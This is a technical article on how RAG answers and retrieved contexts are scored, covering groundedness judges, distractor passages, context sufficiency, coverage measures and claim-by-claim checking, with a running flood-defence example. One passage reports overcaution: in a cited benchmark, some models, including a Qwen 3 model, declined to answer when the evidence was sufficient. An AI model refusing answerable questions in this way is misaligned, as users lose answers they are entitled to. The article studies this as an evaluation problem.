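Taken literally, the TruLens instruction would give this refusal the top groundedness rating even with the passages in view. The same would happen if the flood-defence system said it couldn't find the main funder, even though the name is in the chunks. Answer relevance would penalise a bare refusal, but by default it penalises justified refusals just as heavily.

### Which losses belong to which kind of score

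Averaging hides the effects of error severity, answer length and padding. Groundedness, by definition, does not measure whether an answer is complete or true, so neither holistic nor aggregate scores capture omissions or falsehoods.

| What goes missing | Holistic score | Aggregate score | Is answer relevance meant to catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of errors | Lost | Lost, unless the developer keeps the verdicts | No |
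| Severity | The judge may consider it, but the score doesn't show how much | Lost when all claims count equally | No |
| Effect of length | Depends on whether the judge notices each error | Lost | No |
| Effect of padding | Depends on the judge | Lost, apart from claims that a filter removes | No |
| Omissions | Lost | Lost | Yes, for whole parts of the question |
| Truth | Lost | Lost | Only if the judge recognises the falsehood |
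| Whether a refusal was justified | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | It penalises refusals, justified or not |

A strict holistic rating has the advantage that it can show the effect of length. The top rating on the two-prompt scale in Ragas requires support for every statement. Under the 95% assumption, a perfect judge would give that rating to 77% of five-claim answers but only 36% of 20-claim answers. This only works if the judge notices a single unsupported claim among twenty.

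### Do judges notice one error in a long text?

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Long-form RewardBench* by varying text length. For each of 100 instructions, they had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They then inserted a false statement into one copy of a response and a similar but true statement at the same point in another. A second set used harmful and harmless statements. The number of insertions rose with length, from one to eight, and the total of 7,200 pairs implies that each pair tested a single error.

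In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was fairly good at preferring the clean copy to the one with an error when responses had 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as they got longer. It also did worse when the error was in the middle than near the beginning or end. A small classifier trained to score responses lost much less accuracy as length increased, although it was best at finding errors near the end. The researchers tested only these two models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current judges may do better.

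Studies of other kinds of text have found weaker effects of length. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tested how well models find continuity errors in stories. All 14 models did worse on longer stories, but the correlations between length and performance were only −0.1 to −0.2. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found no steady decline in the judge's performance as outputs grew from 51 to 854 characters. The judge did worst on the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 outputs and the margin of error was wide. Neither study covers the lengths at which Huang and colleagues saw GPT-4o struggle with factual errors.

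Long research reports are closer to the answers that RAG systems now write. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) planted one local fault in each of 200 reports and had 14 judges score the clean and faulty versions separately. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the clean version higher in 47.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35%.

Judges do far better on short answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one error in explanations of three to five sentences, and most of their seven judges scored above 90% on most measures.

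The two studies also used different judging methods, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. Li and colleagues' judges saw two answers side by side and had to choose one, so guessing would have been right half the time. Wang and colleagues' judges scored each report separately, and a tie counted as a failure.

In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four long answers to RAG questions. GPT-4o succeeded 59.6% of the time when it saw all four together, but only 25.1% when it scored them one by one, largely because it often gave different answers the same score. A groundedness judge also rates each answer on its own.

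A judge does better when it assesses a smaller piece of text. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply a rubric to one section of a report at a time, its success rate rose from 38% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. Without a rubric, the gains were only 2.8 and 10.7 points. Judging the whole report still worked better for some faults that depend on the overall task, such as drifting off topic.

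Asking about specific facts may remove the length problem. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge checked 500 facts and was right 92% of the time for short answers and 94% for long ones.

How often judges catch an error also depends on its type. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), answers sometimes adopted a false claim that the experimenters had introduced. Judges caught 84.6% of these errors when the answer followed only the false version, but 66.7% when it gave both the false version and the true one. The flood-defence answer poses a similar difficulty because the same chunks contain both old and new statements.

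Small exaggerations are even harder to judge. Mohammadi's models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score was 6.5. In the last round of hand checks, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on only 20 of 30 parts, and they disagreed mostly about whether an answer had added something to its source. Checking each claim separately would not settle these cases, because the judge would still have to decide whether "most" is close enough to "all".

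## What does a context relevance score miss?

In the running example, the search found every reference claim about cost, funders and the completion date, but none about how the defences performed in the flood. A developer would want to know both things, but couldn't learn either from the original Ragas context relevance score for this search, which is 0.20.

### Four properties under one name

"Relevant context" can mean at least four things:

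- The context contains little irrelevant text.
- It contains enough information to answer the question.
- It covers every part of the question.
- It doesn't repeat itself.

Frameworks differ on which of these properties they measure. Es and colleagues aimed to measure the first, calling a context relevant to the extent that it contains only what the answer needs. The TruLens judge applies the second to one chunk at a time, rating whether each chunk could answer the question. The current Ragas documentation defines its rating as how pertinent the chunks are, but its worked example is about coverage. A user asks when and where Einstein was born, one chunk gives the date and another gives the place, and the pair gets the top score because together they answer both halves of the question.

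The six chunks in the running example look quite different under each meaning:

| Property | Measure | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Little irrelevant text | Useful sentences ÷ all sentences | 8/40 = 0.20 |
| Enough to answer | Yes or no | No |
| Coverage of topics | Topics covered ÷ topics in the question | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Coverage of claims | Reference claims in the chunks ÷ all reference claims | 7/10 = 0.70 |
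| Little repetition | Reference claims in the chunks ÷ useful sentences | 7/8 = 0.88 |

The last measure is rough because one sentence can contain two claims. A team trying to cut its processing costs would care most about the first row, while one whose users complain of incomplete answers needs the third and fourth.

### What the sentence ratio rewards

The original Ragas prompt has no instruction to skip sentences that repeat one another. Suppose the search had returned two more chunks on cost, repeating figures already in the context, instead of the two about the other town. Four more sentences would count as useful and the total would stay at 40. The ratio would rise to 12/40 = 0.30, although the resident would learn nothing new.

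Now suppose the search had kept the original six chunks and added a seventh with ten sentences, one of which gives all three missing claims about the flood. The context would then cover the whole reference answer, but the ratio would fall to 9/50 = 0.18. A developer who tuned the search to raise this score would choose the repetitive context over the complete one.

The ratio also depends on chunk length, which the developer sets. If the developer cut the same documents into chunks half as long, and the search returned only the halves with the useful sentences, the ratio would double to 8/20 = 0.40 with no gain in information. Very short chunks would score highest, but they often lose the surrounding text that shows what they are about, as happened with the chunk that refers only to "the town".

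Ragas dropped the ratio for other reasons, including errors in splitting text into sentences, which affect both counts in the ratio. For example, a program might count a table of building costs as one sentence or as twelve.

The replacement, a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the whole context, avoids that problem and rewards repetition less directly. But a context that covers three of four topics and one that covers a single topic are both "partially relevant". It's also unclear how the judge should rate the seven-chunk context, which answers everything but includes two chunks about another town. A 2 is only for contexts that are "completely relevant", and a judge could reasonably give this one either a 1 or a 2.

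### Irrelevant text that does little harm

The sentence ratio penalises all irrelevant sentences equally, but experiments show that some types of irrelevant text do much more damage than others.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave language models real Google queries, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They then added two kinds of passages. "Distracting" passages were top search results that lacked the answer, such as a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse when the question was about Napoleon's. "Random" passages came from anywhere in a collection of 21 million.

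A small version of Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer. Adding one distracting passage before it cut accuracy to 42.8%. Adding fourteen random passages there instead raised accuracy slightly, to 58.6%. In a more realistic test that started from ordinary search results, adding random text improved accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms.

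That benefit has mostly not held up. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced both results with the original settings, then changed the settings. The original prompt limited answers to five tokens, and the program cut off output after 15. Many answers broke off early or came out malformed, especially when the model was given only the passage containing the answer. Llama 3 scored 14.6% in that condition because most of its outputs were placeholder text.

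Mazuryk and colleagues then used a plainer prompt, proper chat formatting and a limit of 100 tokens. Adding fourteen random passages now lowered accuracy slightly, by between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points across five models.

The sentence ratio greatly exaggerates that harm. Suppose each passage has five sentences and only one sentence, in the answer passage, is useful. Adding fourteen random passages to the answer passage lowers the ratio from 1/5, or 0.20, to 1/75, or about 0.01.

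### Text that resembles an answer

Distracting passages are a more serious problem. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or else return "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the model's probability of taking the bait:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE", given the question and the passage

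They then placed a distracting passage alongside one that contained the answer. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones scored above 0.8. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each kind of distractor for four of their seven models.

| Model | Accuracy with the answer passage alone | Loss from a weak distractor | Loss from a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
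| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 point | 5.9 points |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 8.7 points |

Hard distractors lowered scores by 6 to 11 points across the seven models, including the largest. In one example, the question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". One passage correctly linked it to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other described its first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, yet Falcon 3 3B gave that film as its answer.

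Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several types of distractors. On average, the most distracting passages gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer that it was uncertain, and the least distracting only discussed a related topic.

In the running example, the chunk about the other town is probably a hard distractor, because it gives the kind of fact the resident asked for but never names the town. But the system also took two wrong claims from useful chunks, which contain outdated statements next to current ones. A judge that rates chunks for relevance would mark those chunks as good, even though they led to more errors than the irrelevant ones. Some frameworks count such errors separately as noise sensitivity.

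A better search engine doesn't necessarily remove distractors. Many systems use a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before the generator receives them. Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting, since an irrelevant passage has to look like an answer to rank highly. Over 60% of queries had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten results, according to Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*

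A small share of hard distractors can cause most of the accuracy loss in a very long context. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports results for Qwen 2.5 7B with contexts of different lengths and different mixtures of hard and easier distractors. At about 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 87.0% with no hard distractors, 72.5% when they made up a tenth of the distractors, and 62.5% when they made up four-fifths. The first tenth accounted for more than half of the loss. At about 4,000 tokens, making a tenth of the distractors hard made no real difference.

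*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which the model had to find a number among 50 distractors. Accuracy was 100% when no distractor was easily confused with the right sentence, 67% when one was, and 33% when two were. Each figure comes from only 15 trials. The confusable sentences differed from the right one only in the number, so a person would probably have struggled too.

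*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, measures how much the model's factual accuracy drops when it is given documents that are related to the question but lack the answer. Compared with giving it no documents, the drop was 30–40% in relative terms. After training on examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. When the search finds nothing useful on a topic, like the flood in the running example, a model may therefore do better with no documents than with related ones that lack the answer.

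These studies all tested questions with short answers. In a long answer, a distracting passage may make one claim wrong without affecting the others, and none of the results shows how often that happens.

### Is there enough to answer?

A context can be free of distractors and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. A judge can apply this definition without a reference answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

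A context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false. The chunk that refers only to "the town" could therefore help make a context sufficient while describing the wrong place. Contradictions count against sufficiency, so the old and new statements in the useful chunks might also be a problem, unless the text shows which are current.

Joren and colleagues labelled the contexts in 115 difficult cases by hand as sufficient or insufficient, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of them. They then used the model to label the contexts in three collections of questions. In Musique, whose questions require the reader to combine up to four facts, Gemini labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient.

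The sufficient-context label only partly predicted whether an answer was right. The strongest models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. They sometimes knew the answer from training, guessed correctly between a few options, or found the one fact they were missing. When the context was sufficient, they still gave some wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer.

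Retrieval made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain it.

The sufficiency label was more useful when combined with the model's confidence in its own answer. Joren and colleagues used both to decide when the system should decline to answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2–10%.

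A yes-or-no label is too coarse for a question with several parts. The flood-defence context is labelled insufficient because it lacks one topic of four, and a context that lacked all four would get the same label. Joren and colleagues suggest a graded score as future work. One of their cheaper judges would have particular trouble with multi-part questions because it splits the context into 1,600-token pieces and passes the whole only if at least one piece is sufficient by itself. It would therefore fail a context whose pieces each answered a different part of the question.

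In the test with three-part questions, Mohammadi labelled each part separately. Some of the reference material could easily lead a reader to a false conclusion. In one case, it stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but not what the surcharge covers, so a reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

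Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled the gaps at very different rates depending on the subject. It made unsupported claims about 40% of the uncovered parts in a question on family rights and 97% in one on automating job applications. It also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the material did cover. Labelling each part shows where the context has gaps, but the answer to a covered part can still be flawed.

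Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested small models with several versions of the context for each question. An instruction to decline to answer worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in the passage. Setiawan counts declining as the only correct response to the altered passage, but under Joren and colleagues' definition that passage would be sufficient because it supports a plausible answer.

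Models can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that some models declined to answer when the evidence was sufficient, including a large Qwen 3 model that did so 12% of the time on average. It also reports that many models still gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient.

### Measuring coverage with CRUX

A graded measure of coverage needs a list of what the context should contain. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, built such lists from summaries that people had written of several news articles at once. Their framework, CRUX, works as follows:

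1. The researchers treat the human-written summary as an ideal long answer.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the summary and writes a request of about 50 words that it would satisfy. It also writes 10 or 15 sub-questions about the summary's main points.
3. The same model turns the original articles into short passages that make sense on their own.
4. Acting as a judge, it rates from 0 to 5 how well each passage answers each sub-question. A rating of 3 or more counts as an answer.
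5. The researchers discard any sub-question that none of these passages answers.
6. A program selects passages one at a time, favouring those that answer the most sub-questions, until no passage adds anything. The result serves as the ideal retrieval.

One request is for a report on a graduation ceremony at a New Hampshire school, where the top student ended a speech with a surprise dance. The ten sub-questions include which song he chose, how he prepared his classmates and what he planned to study. Three passages together answer eight of them. The other two are excluded, so full coverage means everything the passages can answer, which may be less than the summary contains.

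CRUX measures coverage in the same way for a retrieved context and for a finished answer:

coverage = sub-questions that the text answers ÷ all answerable sub-questions

To score a context, the program takes the highest rating any passage received for each sub-question. Ten passages that all answer the same sub-question therefore score no higher than the best of them would alone. But the judge rates each passage separately, so it may miss an answer that requires two passages.

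A second measure, density, takes length into account by comparing the context with the ideal retrieval:

density = √[(context's coverage ÷ context's tokens) ÷ (ideal retrieval's coverage ÷ ideal retrieval's tokens)]

The square root reduces the penalty for length, because Ju and colleagues assume that the benefit of extra density shrinks as a context approaches the ideal. A context that has full coverage but is twice as long as necessary scores √0.5, or about 0.71.

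These measures handle the three versions of the flood-defence context much better than the sentence ratio. The calculations treat each of the ten reference claims as a sub-question, and assume that all sentences are the same length and that an ideal context would need 20 of them.

| Context | Sentence ratio | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six chunks | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Repeats in place of the chunks about the other town | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
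| Original chunks plus one about the flood | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Repetition no longer raises the score, and the complete context scores highest. However, neither measure specifically penalises distractors. Density treats the chunks about the other town as harmless padding, equivalent to repeats of the same length.

### How much coverage reaches the answer

Ju and colleagues used 150 requests, 50 from a 2004 summarisation collection called DUC and 100 from a larger one called Multi-News. The search covered roughly 500,000 news passages, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers.

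| What the model received | DUC: context coverage | DUC: answer coverage | Multi-News: context coverage | Multi-News: answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 26.7% | – | 21.4% |
| Results of a keyword search | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Results of the best search pipeline | 53.8% | 44.6% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Ideal retrieval | 100% | 64.6% | 100% | 61.8% |

The pipelines whose answers had the best coverage found little more than half of the needed information. Even with ideal retrieval, the answers on DUC covered only 64.6% of the sub-questions. The information for the other 35% was in the context, but the model left it out or expressed it in a way that the judge didn't recognise.

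The judge's errors probably explain only a small part of the gap, because it found answers to 95.3% of the sub-questions in DUC's human-written summaries. In the graduation example, however, it credited the summary with only four of the eight answers and missed three more that the researchers found in the text.

Context coverage predicted fairly well which search pipeline would lead to the most complete answers. Kendall's tau between the pipeline rankings by context coverage and by answer coverage was 0.68 on DUC and 0.84 on Multi-News. Ju and colleagues also compared context coverage with standard search measures such as nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top of the list. Across 48 randomly assembled DUC contexts, answer coverage correlated at 0.68 with context coverage, 0.58 with recall of relevant passages and 0.56 with nDCG.

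That advantage depended on the size of the context. In the comparison of search pipelines on DUC, coverage did better than nDCG (0.68 against 0.61) when each context had as many passages as the ideal retrieval. With 20 passages, nDCG did better (0.70 against 0.60), and it was also slightly ahead on Multi-News. The clearer benefit of coverage is that a developer can see which sub-questions the context fails to answer.

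Three people checked the judge on 30 answers to ten of the DUC requests. Their coverage scores correlated with the judge's at 0.8 or more, although they agreed only moderately with one another. The judge did worse on single passages, identifying only about 40% of the cases in which people thought a passage answered the sub-question, so it probably underestimates what a context contains.

### Choosing chunks for coverage

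Selecting chunks that differ from one another does not always fix repetitive search results. Ju and colleagues tried a standard method that does this by comparing the embeddings of passages. On DUC, it lowered the coverage of one search engine's results from 52.1% to 42.7%. Two passages can use different words for the same facts, and a passage unlike all the others may add nothing useful.

Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, select documents by the sub-questions they answer. A language model writes ten sub-questions for each request, and a smaller model estimates which of them each candidate document answers. The program repeatedly picks the document that answers the most unanswered sub-questions, until it has ten.

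The method was tested on 56 requests from the 2024 TREC track for RAG systems, using the track's lists of nuggets, which are short statements of the points a good answer should contain. With the method, a ranking score that rewards new nuggets and discounts repeats rose from 0.625 to 0.702, while the documents were just as relevant as before.

Tu and colleagues then tested whether better retrieval led to more complete answers. They compared their method with an ideal selection based on the track's records of which documents contained which nuggets. The same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote both sets of answers from ten documents per request.

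| Measure | Tu and colleagues' method | Ideal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nuggets in the retrieved documents | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Nuggets in the answer | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| Retrieved nuggets that reached the answer | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Factual sentences that the cited documents support | 71.1% | 64.2% |

The ideal selection contained more nuggets, but the answers written from it did not. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the ideal selection made answers worse. Tu and colleagues also compared their method with a search engine that ranks documents one by one. Their method's answers contained slightly more nuggets on the TREC requests and slightly fewer on CRUX's DUC requests, and the average difference was close to zero.

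This seems to conflict with CRUX, in which ideal retrieval clearly improved the answers, but the results may differ because retrieval improved much less in Tu and colleagues' test. On DUC, moving from the best pipeline to ideal retrieval raised context coverage by 46 points and answer coverage by 20. At that rate, the 9-point retrieval improvement in Tu and colleagues' test would raise the answer score by about 4 points, which would be hard to detect with so few requests. Both studies also used small models to write the answers, and stronger models may use more of the retrieved text.

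*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings in which the model received the passage containing the answer more often but answered less accurately. Extra passages may have brought in distractors along with the evidence.

Tu and colleagues got more complete answers without changing the ten retrieved documents, so context coverage stayed at 79.9% throughout. They had the model read its first answer, name the documents it had underused, and write a new answer with those in mind. After two rounds, the share of nuggets in the answer rose from 26.6% to 30.8%, and the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully stated rose from 33.8% to 42.4%. A third round undid part of the gain. Asking for a longer answer from the start had almost no effect.

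## How is an answer checked claim by claim?

Ragas judges every statement in an answer before it averages the verdicts. A claim-by-claim check keeps those verdicts and the evidence for each. It also treats the splitting of the answer as a step that can go wrong. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It cost £14 million" becomes "The town's flood wall cost £14 million".
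3. Drop anything that nobody can check, such as greetings, advice and opinions.
4. Look for evidence. A groundedness check uses the retrieved chunks, while some other methods search the web.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Save the evidence beside the verdict.

Tools differ in the order of these steps, and many combine several in one prompt.

### Six claims from the flood-defence answer

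The table shows the result for six of the twelve claims in the running example, with invented wording.

| Claim | Evidence in the retrieved chunks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town's flood wall cost £14 million. | Chunk 1: "The final bill for the wall was £14 million." | Supported |
| The town's flood wall opened in May. | Chunk 3: "The mayor opened the wall in May." | Supported |
| The council still owes the builder £1 million. | Chunk 2: "The council still owes the builder £1 million." Later in the same chunk: "The council made its last payment in August." | Supported and contradicted |
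| A public appeal raised £500,000 for the town's flood wall. | Chunk 6: "An appeal in the town raised £500,000 for the wall." | Supported |
| The town's pumps cleared the high street within two hours in the January flood. | None | Not found |
| One of the town's floodgates leaked in the January flood. | None | Not found |

The table lets a resident use the £14 million figure and ask the council about the flood, whereas a score of 0.75 alone would leave them to trust or distrust the whole answer. It also shows the developer that the collection needs a document about the flood. The third row reveals a conflict that a yes-or-no check for support would hide, and the quoted sentences show that the council has since paid.

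The table still shows whether the chunks support each claim, not whether the claim is true. The fourth claim passes even though chunk 6 describes another town. The last two rows look the same, even though the leak happened and the model invented the claim about the pumps.

Saving the evidence matters most when the verdicts look perfect. In *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Irany and Akwafuo (2026) had a judge model check 200 claims from answers to 25 biomedical questions, and it found all 200 supported. No human expert checked the verdicts, so the answers may have been faithful or the judge may have been too lenient. A reader with the saved passages could check a sample of the verdicts.

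### From FActScore to RAGVUE

Min and colleagues established the method in 2023 with FActScore. A language model split each biography into individual facts, and people corrected its output. Other people then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. The researchers later automated the process and reported that the resulting scores had an error rate below 2%.

Their definition assumes that the source does not contradict itself. This is roughly true of Wikipedia pages about people, but not of the flood-defence chunks, which contain both an old and a new statement about the council's debt.

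The same study shows why it is harder than it looks to establish that a claim is unsupported. The team examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine. For 23% of them, no single sentence was enough to decide, so someone had to read whole pages. One claim said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra*, and the annotators rejected it because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. A checker that reads less of the source can't reject such a claim with the same confidence.

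FActScore suits biographies because nearly every sentence in them states a checkable fact. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for answers that mix facts with advice, opinions and figures of speech. Its extractor works on one sentence at a time, but is also given the question, up to three sentences before and one after. It extracts only claims about a single event or state, including any details of time or place needed to identify it. Annotators preferred its claims to those of SAFE, an extractor based on FActScore's prompt, in 334 of 360 judgements.

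VeriScore then searches Google for each claim. When people labelled 320 claims using the search results, they judged 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. Most of the rest had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases as "unsupported". This merging loses useful information when claims are checked against a company's own files, where a contradiction may point to an outdated document. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure of factual accuracy, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

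Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, added a step for handling ambiguous sentences. Suppose a sentence credits AI with progress in energy and farming at two companies. It could mean both kinds of progress at each company, or one at each. Their extractor, Claimify, rewrites the sentence if the context settles the meaning. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It also puts inferred words in square brackets so readers can see what the answer didn't state.

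Claimify and three other extractors, all using GPT-4o, extracted claims from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. One of them, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
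| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

About one in nine of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the answer, so a checker could count the extractor's mistake against the answer. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding such claims before checking the rest. VeriScore's claims rarely misrepresented the answer but captured little more than half of its checkable details, so errors in the rest would go unchecked. Claimify best balanced accuracy and coverage, but its designers also devised the test, and GPT-4o did most of the grading.

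Newer models miss fewer claims. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of claims in peer reviews, GPT-5-mini extracted claims with an F1 of 0.915, compared with 0.707 for the small model Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.889, so most of the gap came from claims it missed. The project still used Qwen3-4B because of the cost of processing so much text.

*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) extracts and checks claims in one call to a judge model. The judge labels each claim as supported, partially hallucinated or fully hallucinated, and both kinds of hallucination count as failures. A claim may paraphrase the evidence, but names, places and dates must match it exactly. RAGVUE as a whole, which also scores retrieval and answer quality, took 18.9 seconds per item, about as long as Ragas, which took 18.3.

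RAGVUE was tested on 100 synthetic items built from yes-or-no questions. Its groundedness scores had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.492, which is possible only if almost every answer scored 0 or 1. The test is therefore weak evidence of how RAGVUE would score a long answer with nine supported claims and three unsupported ones.

### Evidence on both sides, with a guarantee

A checker that stops at the first supporting sentence would pass the claim about the council's debt. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that returns two sets of passages for each claim, one that appears to support it and one that appears to refute it.

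In one example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The method puts the first version in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set.

The sets come with a statistical guarantee, based on a technique called conformal prediction. For the supporting set, with a target of 90%, it works like this:

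1. People collect claims and mark which passages really support each one. Suppose there are 99 claims, each with at least one supporting passage.
2. A language model estimates the probability that each passage supports its claim.
3. For each claim, a program records the highest probability given to a truly supporting passage.
4. The program ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its threshold.
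5. For a new claim, it returns every passage whose probability is at or above the threshold.

The new claim also has a best supporting passage, whose probability would take some place in a ranking of 100. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, every place is equally likely. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold:

P(the set contains at least one truly supporting passage) ≥ 1 − α, where α = 0.10

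The guarantee holds even with a poor model, because the threshold falls and the program returns more passages. The refuting set has its own threshold and 90% guarantee. If a claim has evidence on both sides, the chance that both sets contain a valid passage is at least 80%.

The guarantee holds only if the new claims are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones and the retrieved passages include some valid evidence. It doesn't apply to the two flood claims in the table because their chunks contain no valid evidence. The debt claim would cause a different problem because the old and new statements share a chunk. The model divides a total probability of 1 among support, contradiction and neither, so one chunk can't score highly for both support and contradiction. The developer would have to split the chunk into smaller passages first.

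On VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with different revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs, the supporting sets reached 92.1% and the refuting sets 92.9%, against a target of 90%. The supporting sets contained 3.3 passages on average, and fewer than half of those passages actually supported the claim. On FEVER, another collection of claims, the supporting sets reached only 83.3% and the refuting sets 81.5%, even with thresholds calibrated on FEVER itself. With a target of 80%, the refuting sets fell short by 12.7 percentage points. Jenkins and Cardei suggest that claims about different Wikipedia pages vary too much to be interchangeable.

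The guarantee also covers only the passages, not the verdict. In a small trial with a working RAG system, the search found no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. Most of the claims were remarks about missing information. The method still labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims with no evidence for or against them. The method is better suited to choosing passages for a human reviewer than to producing an automatic score.

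### Claims split too finely or too coarsely

No rule determines how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags. An extractor could make one claim for each state, but it could also add the claim "California exists". Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

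These choices change the score. Suppose one extractor splits "The town's flood wall cost £14 million" into "The town has a flood wall", "The wall cost money" and "The cost was £14 million", and splits the other two correct claims about cost in the same way. Another extractor keeps those three claims whole but splits each of the three unsupported claims about the flood into three. The claim about the pumps becomes "The pumps ran during the January flood", "The pumps cleared the high street" and "Clearing it took less than two hours".

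| How the extractor splits the same answer | Supported claims | All claims | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per fact | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Three correct cost claims split into three each | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |
| Three unsupported flood claims split into three each | 9 | 18 | 0.50 |

The answer is identical in all three rows, so a change of extractor could be mistaken for a large change in the system's quality.

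Recent prompts still differ in how much they allow in one claim. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial questions, requires each extracted claim to contain exactly one value, event, source or causal statement. Under the prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), facts should be "granular but not oversegmented", and several objects stay together if the same statement applies to all of them. A sentence naming three funders could therefore yield three claims under the first prompt and one under the second.

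Claims can also be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a checker might accept "The £14 million wall kept the January flood out of the town" when the evidence confirms only the price.

One remedy is to check the parts but give the sentence one verdict. *CREDENCE* (2026) marks a sentence as refuted if the evidence refutes any part, uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported otherwise. Splitting a sentence more finely then no longer adds verdicts. But a sentence with four supported parts and one refuted part is marked as refuted, so the reader still needs to see the result for each part.

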